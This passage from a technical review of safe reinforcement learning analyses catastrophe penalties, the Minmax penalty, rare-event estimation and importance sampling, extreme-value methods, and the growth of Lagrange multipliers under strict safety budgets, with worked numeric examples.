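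The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. The theorem assumes that the true next state is always among those the models predict, and that the agent plans for the worst of these predictions. Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst made the agent too cautious and seemed to hamper exploration. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded data. It uses the limit on time to failure to calculate how much to lower the reward critic's value estimates for unsafe actions.

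### Penalties in a noisy world

These bounds assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. On a slippery floor, an agent may fail whatever it does, so it can only make failure more or less likely. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. Such a policy may still fail sometimes.

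Their episodes have no discount and end when the agent reaches a terminal state, which may be a goal or an unsafe state. They describe the environment with two numbers:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
- The controllability C (unrelated to the expected cost C(π)) measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as noise overwhelms the agent's actions.

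Read literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so we have to exclude such pairs, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues do in their example.

If rewards per step lie between R_min and R_max, the agent receives the following reward on entering an unsafe state, or R_min if that is lower:

(R_min − R_max) × D/C

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this the Minmax penalty. It's a negative number whose size is again a gain divided by a risk. The most one policy can gain over another is roughly (R_max − R_min) × D, and the risk is C, the smallest difference in safety that could be at stake.

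#### The chain-walk

The paper illustrates the idea with a chain of four states. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and every step costs 1. If entering the unsafe state also costs 1, the best policy without noise is to go straight there, since that ends the episode soonest. Any penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. Here D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives exactly this threshold.

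According to a theorem by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe and any smaller one makes it unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. The claim about smaller penalties can't be right as stated, because the agent needs hardly any penalty if the safest route also earns the most reward, as in the first version of the satellite task.

The paper's chain-walk results also contradict the claim. When the noise is close to the level at which the agent loses all control, a penalty based on controllability alone, without the factor D, still produces safe policies. The chain-walk is small enough to check by hand. With noise, each action at the start has the other action's effect with some probability, and the state halfway to the goal holds the agent back with the same probability.

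| Noise | Controllability C | Minmax penalty (D/C) | Penalty without the diameter (1/C) | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 50 | 2.96 |

The penalty the agent needs rises only from 2 to about 3, while the formula's value grows without limit. Noise makes the two actions more alike in both risk and reward, so the gain per unit of risk barely changes. The formula overstates the penalty because it divides the largest conceivable gain by the smallest difference in risk, and these may come from different pairs of policies.

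A later poster version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) corrects the claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards, and uses D and C only to bound it from below and above. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large problem. A finite penalty is still enough even in a noisy world, and a designer who knew D and C could still calculate one that is large enough.

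#### Learning the penalty

Since D and C are hard to estimate, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent find a penalty as it learns. The agent sets its penalty for unsafe states using the difference between the lowest and highest values it has ever estimated for any state, so the penalty can only grow. The rule leaves C out, which is correct only for deterministic tasks. In a noisy task, each accidental failure lowers the agent's value estimates, which tends to raise the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) still use this rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no settings to tune.

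The researchers first tried the method in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 per step, and slips in a random direction a quarter of the time. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced avoiding the lava against learning quickly, and did it well. When the researchers varied the chance of slipping from zero to one half, the learned penalty grew with the noise. The failure rate also grew, which was unavoidable because the agent starts next to the lava.

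The more demanding test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal among obstacles. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared their learned-penalty method with an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones, Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method. The three baselines earned high returns but collided relatively often. The learned penalty led to far fewer collisions but also lower returns.

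This is evidence for the reward-penalty approach, but the constrained methods it was compared with had a budget of zero. That budget worked best among the values the researchers tried, but no policy can stay strictly below it. The constrained methods' poor results may therefore be due more to how such methods behave at a zero budget than to constraints in general.

In a simpler Safety Gym task, where the robot only had to drive around one large obstacle, adding noise to its actions made little difference to failures or returns. The researchers acknowledge that their policies are very risk-averse. The method also covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a baby.

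### The same condition with a human overseer

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a similar condition for a system with two decision-makers. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks for guidance, while a human either trusts the agent or oversees it. Both receive a large penalty whenever the system carries out an unsafe action, and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The paper shows that if some combination of policies never leads to an unsafe action, a large enough penalty for unsafe actions makes every unsafe combination worse than the best safe one.

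In the grid experiment, the penalty was 50, compared with 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero during training. Each measurement used 50 test runs, which would usually miss a risk of one in a thousand.

### When some risk is unavoidable or allowed

Most of these theorems require a policy that carries no risk. If a gust of wind can blow the robot off the shelf from every position, the viability kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to disturbances that the agent can always counteract. For disturbances the agent can't always counteract, they recommend a constraint that permits a small risk, and they expect a penalty to make the agent's policy worse. *ROSARL* avoids the problem by requiring only the smallest possible risk, but its agent must then give up any amount of reward for even a slight reduction in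 risk.

The problem of ties seen with the two policies returns when a constraint permits a small risk. Massiani and colleagues show this in an example with a discount factor of 0.1 and a risk limit of 0.01. In effect, the agent chooses once between staying where it is, which earns nothing, and moving to a failure state, which earns a reward. If it moves with probability θ, its expected reward and its risk are both 0.1θ after discounting. The limit requires 0.1θ ≤ 0.01, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1.

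Now replace the limit with a penalty K. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so it carries another factor of 0.1, and the agent maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1K)

If K is below 10, the agent always moves, and its risk is ten times the limit. If K is above 10, it never moves and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every value of θ is equally good, so the correct policy is optimal, but so are always moving and never moving. The penalised objective does not depend on the limit of 0.01.

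This explains why the theorems don't show that a huge cost M rules out the catastrophe under an expected-cost constraint with a positive budget d. The constraint still permits a risk of up to d/M. If that limit binds, the correct effective penalty is exactly at the tie between taking the risk and avoiding it, however large M is, whereas the theorems require a penalty above the tie.

With a budget of zero, however, the dual update can raise λ but never lower it, because costs are never negative. In the two-policy example, λM would rise past 2,000, the agent would stop using the fast policy, and λ would stop changing. With exact calculations, this process stops because a finite threshold K* exists.

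### When a neural network estimates the values

The claim that larger penalties do no harm depends on storing a separate, exact value for each state. Training a neural network on one state also changes its predictions for similar states, so a huge negative value just beyond the edge of the shelf can lower the predicted values of safe positions nearby. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for learned policies.

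They also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. This weakens the most attractive feature of their theorem, that a designer who doesn't know K* can simply choose a very large penalty. Practitioners sometimes work around the exploration problem. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with fixed penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step. For a simulated drone, the researchers started the penalised training from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor exploration at the beginning.

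*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in which an agent that becomes safer collects fewer examples of constraint violations. Its estimate of which states are safe then gets worse, which eventually makes its policy less safe. In the exact theory, an agent never needs to see another failure if the cost of failure is above the threshold, but an agent that uses a neural network may need to keep seeing failures to estimate accurately where they occur.

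## Rare events, large numbers and noisy gradients

The calculations so far mostly assume that the designer knows p, the probability of a catastrophe in one episode. During training, the agent has to estimate the risk from recorded episodes. Almost none of them contain a catastrophe, and a larger M doesn't change how many do.

### What one batch of episodes can show

Suppose an agent runs N independent episodes. Each one costs M with probability p and otherwise costs nothing, so the cost of a single episode has a variance of M²p(1 − p). Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N, which gives the measured average cost a standard deviation of

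M√(p(1 − p)/N)

The true expected cost is Mp. Dividing the standard deviation by Mp gives the relative error, and M cancels:

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

The product pN is the expected number of catastrophes in the batch. With 100 expected catastrophes, the agent can measure the risk to within about 10 per cent, whether each one costs 1 or a billion. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, apply the same formula to a failure probability of one in a billion, for which a relative error below 10 per cent would take 100 billion samples.

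With p = 0.00001, M = 1,000,000 and a budget of d = 10, the expected cost per episode is exactly 10, so the policy just meets the budget, but no single batch of 1,000 episodes can show this. About 99 per cent of batches contain no catastrophe and have a measured cost of zero. The rest have a measured cost of 1,000 or more. The standard deviation of the measured cost is 100, ten times the expected cost. The dual update uses the same measurement, so λ falls a little after most batches and jumps after a few.

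Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 10 million episodes, or 10,000 such batches. The policy normally changes after every batch, so most of those episodes would come from policies that the agent no longer uses.

M cancels out of the relative error only for a fixed policy. Raising M lowers the implied risk cap d/M, and measuring a risk at the cap to within 10 per cent takes about 100M/d episodes. Checking whether the agent meets the constraint therefore takes ten times as many episodes when M is ten times as large.

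### Verifying a small risk

Showing that a risk is below some limit takes fewer episodes than measuring it, provided that no catastrophe occurs during the test. If the risk were p, the chance of n episodes without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)^n. Once this falls to 5 per cent, the designer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is no higher than p. The required number is

n = log(0.05)/log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

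For p = 0.00001 this is about 300,000 episodes. A single catastrophe during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000. All of these episodes must come from the final policy, after training has stopped.

By the same rule, Overman and Bayati's 50 test runs per measurement can support only a claim that the risk is below about 6 per cent, even if every run is safe. It would take about 300 million test episodes to verify the earlier deployment target of at most a 1 per cent chance of any catastrophe in a million episodes.

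### From the cost estimate to the policy gradient

To see how this noise affects training, suppose the two-policy agent currently goes fast in half of its episodes and learns from batches of 1,000 episodes. The fast policy earns 2 more than the safe one and causes a catastrophe once in a thousand episodes, so each batch contains 0.5 catastrophes on average.

The agent learns one parameter, the share q of fast episodes. To estimate how L changes with q, it compares the average penalised reward of the 500 fast episodes with that of the 500 safe ones. If there is no catastrophe, the difference is +2, which pushes the agent towards going fast. At the break-even effective penalty of 2,000, each catastrophe lowers the average of the fast episodes by 4, so one catastrophe turns the difference into −2. Over many batches the differences average zero, which is the correct value at break-even.

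But 61 per cent of batches contain no catastrophe. These all push the agent towards the fast policy equally strongly, whatever M is, because they contain no evidence that going fast is dangerous. If λ stays the same and M rises tenfold, the effective penalty becomes 20,000 and a single catastrophe turns the difference into −38. The average is now −18, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation has also grown tenfold, from about 3 to about 28, while the reward signal is still 2.

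#### The cost critic

The cost critic could help, because it can apply what the agent learned from earlier catastrophes to batches that contain none. However, it has to learn from the same episodes, in which catastrophes are rare.

The simplest possible critic is a running average for one state that moves a thousandth of the way towards each new outcome. With p = 0.00001 and M = 1,000,000, the correct prediction is 10. A catastrophe raises the prediction by about 1,000. The prediction then takes about 4,600 ordinary episodes to fall back to 10, and it keeps falling towards zero because the next catastrophe is on average 100,000 episodes away. The long-run average of the predictions is correct, but the critic is within a factor of two of the correct prediction only a little over 1 per cent of the time.

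A neural network can pool information from similar states, which helps if it generalises well, but there is some evidence that this is difficult for rare events. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, chose a different statistical model to estimate crash probability because neural networks are sensitive to imbalanced data and tend to forget what they learned earlier. Corso and colleagues tried adding a critic-like network that predicted failure probabilities, and it made their results worse. They suspect that the network had trouble representing such small numbers. A large M would scale these numbers up to a convenient size but would not change the relative noise in the training data.

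#### Normalisation and clipping

Common training code also rescales the signal, which can undo the designer's choice of M. An action's advantage is the amount by which its outcome beats the critic's prediction. Many implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

In a batch without a catastrophe, the two-policy agent's advantages are +1 for fast episodes and −1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1. One catastrophe with an effective penalty of 2,000 raises the standard deviation to about 63. Dividing by this shrinks the difference between fast and safe episodes from 2 to about 0.03, so the agent learns almost nothing about reward from that batch. The catastrophe's advantage becomes about −32, a magnitude equal to the square root of the batch size. At a penalty of 20,000, the catastrophe's advantage is still about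 −32, but the difference between fast and safe episodes is only 0.003.

Gradient clipping has a similar effect. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit and keeps its direction. Corso and colleagues, for example, used a limit of 1.0. The table shows how strongly each version pushes the two-policy agent towards the fast policy (positive) or the safe one (negative), leaving out chance variation in the rewards.

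| Treatment of the gradient | Effective penalty | Push with no catastrophe | Push with one catastrophe | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,000 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 20,000 | +2 | −38 | −18 |
| Clipped at 1 | 2,000 | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Clipped at 1 | 20,000 | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Normalised advantages | 2,000 | +2 | −0.03 | +1.2 |
| Normalised advantages | 20,000 | +2 | −0.06 | +1.2 |

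A penalty of 20,000 is ten times what it takes to rule out the fast policy in an exact calculation. But with clipping or normalisation, the average push is still towards the fast policy and hardly depends on the penalty. Under clipping, the pushes balance when half of all batches contain a catastrophe, which happens when the agent goes fast in about 69 per cent of its episodes. Raising the penalty M further doesn't move that point, and the designer would see no error message.

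Larger batches solve this problem. With 100,000 episodes, the agent sees about 50 catastrophes per batch at first, and at a penalty of 20,000 the gradient almost always points in the right direction, however much the code shortens it. Subtracting the average from the cost advantages without rescaling them also avoids the normalisation problem. Adam, the optimiser that Corso and colleagues used, may also cause problems because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes.

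PPO instead clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. In an illustrative experiment, *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found that this clipping prevents catastrophic instability but does little to reduce the gradient's variance.

### The curse of rarity

Researchers on self-driving cars call this problem the "curse of rarity". Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most driving data carries so little information about dangerous events that the amount needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. At the safety level of human drivers, recording one fatality would take about 100 million miles of driving on average. They argue that collecting more data isn't enough, because the gradient estimate also becomes noisier relative to its true value, which can mislead the training.

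Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events, which contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and rare critical events, which contribute all of it. The usual estimate averages over all events, while an alternative uses the same total number of samples but sets the contribution of every normal event to zero. Liu and Feng prove that both estimates are correct on average and that the alternative is never noisier. If critical events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the alternative's variance is at most ρ times that of the usual estimate. With one critical event in a million, zeroing the normal events' contributions could reduce the variance a millionfold.

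That last result holds only if the squared gradient contribution is independent of whether an event is critical. Liu and Feng think this is plausible early in training, when the network is random and normal events produce as much noise as critical ones. The condition fails when the cost signal is 0 or M and there is no critic. Episodes without a catastrophe then add nothing to the cost gradient, so discarding them removes no noise from it. The noise comes from the catastrophes, and the agent can reduce it only by encountering more of them.

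Liu and Feng also warn against counting only crashes as critical events, because a car also needs to learn from near misses, which show which actions avoided a crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for crash prediction by calculating Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveals about an unknown quantity. Learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient, and adding near misses reduces the variance without requiring more crashes.

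Suppose a robot has a near miss in one episode out of a hundred, and one near miss in a thousand becomes a catastrophe. The catastrophe risk is 0.00001, as before. A batch of 1,000 episodes now contains about ten near misses, so their rate can be measured with a relative error of about 32 per cent, compared with 1,000 per cent from counting catastrophes. But the designer has to know the one-in-a-thousand ratio, and it has to stay the same as the agent changes its behaviour. If the agent learned to avoid only the harmless kind of near miss, the estimated catastrophe risk would fall while the actual risk stayed the same.

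Later work has mostly used these ideas to predict or test for danger. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the probability of a dangerous event from the current state. They train it in several stages, each with a higher concentration of critical data than the last. They report that earlier methods tended either to be too cautious or to miss such events. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) focuses learning on the situations where a simplified model of the vehicle and the real vehicle differ most in safety.

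### Importance sampling

If catastrophes are too rare in ordinary episodes, a designer with a simulator can use importance sampling. The simulator draws its random events, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other cars, from a proposal distribution that makes catastrophes more common. To correct for this, the designer weights each episode by its natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal. To estimate the risk, the designer adds up the weights of the episodes that ended in catastrophe and divides by the total number of episodes.

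In the batch example, suppose the proposal raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.00001 to 0.1, and every catastrophic episode has the same weight, 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 episodes then contains about 100 catastrophes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001. The relative error is about 9.5 per cent. Without the proposal, it would take around 11 million episodes to get the error that low.

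The weight also reduces the cost that each catastrophe adds in training, from 1,000,000 to 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100. The standard deviation of the measured cost falls from 100 to about 1. Importance sampling thus replaces a rare, huge cost with a frequent, moderate one, while the expected cost stays at 10.

These savings depend on a good proposal. The ideal proposal generates only catastrophes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that a single episode would then give the exact answer, but constructing the proposal requires knowing that answer. Their proposal for a car cutting in front of another was about 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

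A poor proposal can be worse than none, because if it rarely generates one kind of catastrophe, most batches will underestimate the risk and the few that include it will have enormous weights. Liu and Feng add that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of random variables, which is why most tests of this kind cover only short scenes with few road users. High variance also affects methods that use importance weights to reuse data from older policies. In the experiment in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, the weights improved data efficiency but greatly increased the gradient's variance.

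#### Learning where the catastrophes are

Adaptive methods start with an imperfect proposal and improve it. Corso and colleagues build on one called the cross-entropy method, which repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes under the current proposal and calculate their weights.
2. Rank the episodes by how close they came to failure.
3. Set a temporary failure threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, the worst episodes, counts as failures. The threshold never becomes stricter than the real one.
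4. Adjust the proposal to make those episodes more likely, taking their weights into account.

As the batches become more dangerous, the temporary threshold moves towards the real one. The method can therefore start without any examples of real failure, as long as it can measure how close each episode came to failing.

In the version by Corso and colleagues, a neural network chooses each disturbance based on the current state. They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push against it. The pendulum falls over in about 1 in 40,000 episodes in one variant and 1 in 50,000 in the other. With 50,000 episodes, ordinary sampling misestimated the failure probability by about 100 per cent on average, because a sample of that size contains only about one failure on average. The best versions of the new method were wrong by 10 to 11 per cent. Ordinary sampling would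 need four to five million episodes to reach a relative error of 10 per cent.

A pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. In the variant with continuous forces, a single proposal tended to cover only one direction, so the estimated risk was about half the true risk. Using two proposals, which could each cover a different direction, reduced the average bias to 4 per cent. In early trials with many disturbances to choose at once, both of the researchers' algorithms failed.

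*Accelerated policy evaluation*, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats the environment as an opponent that learns to cause crashes. It estimates the probability of a crash from every state. After each step, it takes 1 if there was a crash, or the new state's estimate if there wasn't, and multiplies that value by the importance weight. It moves the previous state's estimate towards the result. It then adjusts the opponent, which should choose an event that doubles the estimated crash probability about twice as often as the event would naturally occur. In small problems with a separate estimate for each state, this process converges to the ideal proposal.

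In a grid where an agent failed about four times in a thousand, the method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. For a car turning left at an intersection, with a crash probability of 0.0000017, the method converged in about 1,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues compare this with 1,762,193 for ordinary sampling.

The larger number in this comparison, from the zero-event formula above, is how many episodes it would take to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. Estimating the risk to within 10 per cent by ordinary sampling would take about 59 million episodes. But the new method didn't reach that accuracy. Over five runs, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0000029, more than the crash probability itself. It found crashes very efficiently, but a single run could not reliably measure how likely they were.

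Both methods evaluate a fixed policy, but an agent's policy changes during training, so the proposal has to change with it. Xu and colleagues leave training agents against such an opponent to future work. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses part of the problem by collecting data with a policy chosen to minimise the variance of the gradient. Its theoretical analysis shows that this lowers variance without introducing bias. The method could help when the agent's own actions lead to catastrophes, but the agent still cannot control the weather or other drivers.

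### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Without an adjustable simulator, the agent has to learn about extreme costs from the episodes it experiences. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used in finance and insurance, estimates the size of very rare losses from more common large ones. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses it to train agents that minimise CVaR, the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes.

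The simplest way to estimate CVaR is to average the worst episodes in the batch. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) note in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that the gradient then effectively uses only αN of the N episodes and becomes very noisy when α is small. They recommend importance sampling to reduce the noise. In one of the tests by Davar and colleagues, α was 0.002 and a batch had 2,000 episodes, so the simple method used only four of them.

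Their algorithm, POTPG, uses more of the batch. It picks a threshold u somewhere between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the costs and looks at how far each larger cost exceeds it. To these excesses it fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves with a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a higher ξ means a heavier tail. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. The estimate is then

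CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Here s is the share of episodes above the threshold, divided by α. To get a gradient, the algorithm changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates the batch again with the same random numbers and threshold, and records how the estimate changes. It repeats this for each parameter, then updates the policy.

The estimate is sensitive to the fitted shape parameter ξ. If a fifth of the episodes exceed u = 10, with σ = 2 and α = 0.002, the formula gives a CVaR of about 58 at ξ = 0.4 and about 139 at ξ = 0.6. The estimate also depends on the threshold u, because the curve may not fit the tail if u is too low, and there are too few excesses to fit if u is too high. POTPG chooses u with a series of statistical tests and falls back on the simple average if no threshold passes.

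Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on costs drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, so the fitted curve had exactly the right form. It found the best policy faster than simple averaging did, especially when the tail was heavy. They then applied it to a financial institution that had sold an option and wanted to limit its worst losses. POTPG was again clearly more accurate than simple averaging, and the advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price paths than with 10,000. Neither method reached the true optimum, because both are biased when the sample is finite.

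Changing the parameters one at a time is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid this by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the estimate with respect to all parameters at once. In a similar hedging problem, their agents lost less in extreme scenarios than agents trained with simple averaging, and behaved much like them under normal conditions. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same family of curves to model the tail of the cost in constrained reinforcement learning, and reuses extreme samples from earlier policies to reduce the variance.

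These methods all assume that moderately bad episodes provide information about catastrophic ones. This assumption is reasonable for financial losses, which come in every size. It fails for a cost that is always either 0 or M, because a batch without a catastrophe contains only zeros. To use extreme value theory, a designer would have to record a graded quantity, such as the speed of an impact or the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Even then, the assumption could fail if the worst accidents have a different cause from the minor ones, such as a sensor that usually works but occasionally detects nothing.

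## Why the Lagrange multiplier can grow without limit

In the two-policy example, raising M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the correct multiplier from 0.2 to 0.002, so a huge catastrophe cost should require only a tiny λ. Yet under strict safety limits, λ often climbs until the agent stops pursuing its task. Training computes λ as a running total of measured violations instead of solving the exact problem that defines the correct multiplier, so λ can end up far above the correct value. Some constraints also have no finite correct value.

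### When the budget leaves little slack

The correct multiplier is certain to be finite if the problem meets Slater's condition, which requires a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget. *CSPO*, for instance, assumes that such a policy exists.

The size of that margin limits the size of λ. Let π₀ be a strictly feasible policy, J* the best return that any policy can earn within the budget, and λ* the correct multiplier. Since there is no gap between the constrained problem and its dual, the highest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is J*. The policy π₀ cannot exceed it:

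J(π₀) + λ*(d − C(π₀)) ≤ J*

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π₀)) / (d − C(π₀))

The numerator is the reward the agent would give up by following π₀, and the denominator is the part of the budget that π₀ leaves unused. Suppose that catastrophes are the only cost, that the lowest achievable catastrophe probability is p_min, and that the returns of any two policies differ by at most R. Then

λ* ≤ R / (d − M × p_min)

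If some policy carries no risk, the bound is R/d, whatever the value of M. If every policy carries some risk, raising M reduces the slack until none is left. The table shows this for R = 2, d = 1 and p_min = 0.000001.

| Catastrophe cost M | Unused budget of the safest policy | Upper bound on λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 900,000 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 990,000 | 0.01 | 200 |
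| 1,000,000 | 0 | none |
| above 1,000,000 | negative | no policy meets the constraint |

These are worst cases. If the safe policy in the two-policy example had a catastrophe probability of 0.000001, the correct multiplier at M = 990,000 would still be about 0.002, because the fast policy takes a thousand times the risk to earn its extra 2. λ* would come near 200 only if some policy earned 2 more than the safest one with about 1 per cent more risk.

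With a continuous range of choices, λ* can grow without limit. Suppose the car that earns more by following the vehicle ahead more closely now earns an extra 2√(p − p_min) at a collision probability of p. Then λ* is about 0.01 at M = 990,000 and about 1 at M = 999,999, and it keeps rising as M approaches a million.

When M is above a million, even the safest policy exceeds the budget of 1. At M = 2,000,000 its expected cost is 2, so the dual update adds an average of η to λ per round throughout training. A designer who sees λ rising can't tell whether the agent is still learning to be safe or whether M has made the constraint impossible to meet. Training an agent to minimise cost alone would give some idea of p_min, but measuring a risk of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes about 100 million episodes.

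### A budget of zero

A zero budget acts as a hard constraint. Because costs are never negative, no policy can have an expected cost strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the dual update never lowers λ.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) derives this growth from the fact that the Lagrangian's gradient with respect to λ equals the total violation, and adds that the problem gets worse the longer training runs. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) repeats the derivation for teams of robots and describes zero violations as the normal requirement there. It also lists problems that earlier researchers observed in Lagrangian methods with a zero threshold: sharp drops in performance during training, and runs that never converge or converge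 to poor policies.

A multiplier that never falls may still level off, as it does in the two-policy example once the agent drops the fast policy completely. But a neural network policy typically gives every action some probability, so its expected cost never reaches zero and λ keeps rising. The increases still add up to a finite total if training shrinks the probability of dangerous actions quickly enough. Many training methods deliberately keep the agent's actions somewhat random so that it explores, which can stop that probability from shrinking fast enough and let λ grow without limit.

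Suppose exploration keeps the agent on the fast policy in one episode out of a thousand. Its catastrophe probability is 0.000001, so at M = 1,000,000 its expected cost is 1. With a step size of η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 per round on average and reaches about 100 after 10,000 rounds. The effective penalty λM is then 100 million, although any penalty above 2,000 would have been enough. Raising M tenfold makes the effective penalty grow a hundred times as fast, because λ grows ten times as fast and is multiplied by an M that is ten times as large.

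*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero. The agent committed few violations, but its reward was close to zero.

### What one catastrophe does to the multiplier

With a positive budget, λ can fall again, but measurement noise may keep it far from the correct value. In the earlier batch example, the agent runs 1,000 episodes per batch with M = 1,000,000 and d = 10. A single catastrophe gives a measured cost of 1,000, which is 990 over budget, so λ rises by 990η. A batch without a catastrophe is 10 under budget and lowers λ by only 10η, so it takes 99 such batches to reverse the increase.

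Suppose the two-policy agent trains in this way with η = 0.00001. One catastrophe lifts λ from its correct value of 0.002 to 0.0119, so the effective penalty jumps from 2,000 to 11,900. If the agent responds fully to each change in λ, it stays safe for about 99 rounds while λ drifts back down. Once λ drops below 0.002, the agent goes fast in every episode until the next catastrophe, which has a 63 per cent chance of occurring in any given batch.

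Over many such cycles, the agent goes fast in about 1 per cent of its batches, the share the constraint permits. But throughout each of those batches, its catastrophe probability is 0.001, a hundred times the implied risk cap.

The jumps also explain how λ can be too large when M is huge, even though the correct λ is small. At M = 10,000,000, the correct multiplier falls to 0.0002, while the jump from one catastrophe grows to almost 0.1. Each catastrophe then raises λ by 500 times its correct value instead of five times. To keep the jump's relative size constant, the designer would have to cut η about a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in M.

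The drawback of reducing η is that more catastrophes must happen before λ reaches the right level. If each catastrophe raises λ by a tenth of the correct multiplier, the agent has to cause about ten catastrophes to bring λ from zero to the correct value. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

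Noise can make λ grow without limit even when the agent's policy meets the budget exactly. Suppose the policy also stays fixed, perhaps because gradient clipping makes the effect of λ negligible. The rises and falls in λ would then cancel on average, except that λ cannot go below zero. Because this floor blocks some of the falls, the average λ grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds it is about 8,000η, or 0.08 in the example, which is forty times the correct value.

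### How a large multiplier disrupts learning

The policy gradient is the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. As So and Fan note, its size therefore grows in proportion to λ while the agent is violating the constraint. An update that was suitable at λ = 1 becomes a hundred times too large at λ = 100 and can undo much of what the agent has learned.

Stooke and colleagues keep the updates to a consistent size by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. This doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. But So and Fan object that the reward gradient vanishes as λ grows. At λ = 99, reward has only 1 per cent of the weight, and it can't regain any if λ can only rise.

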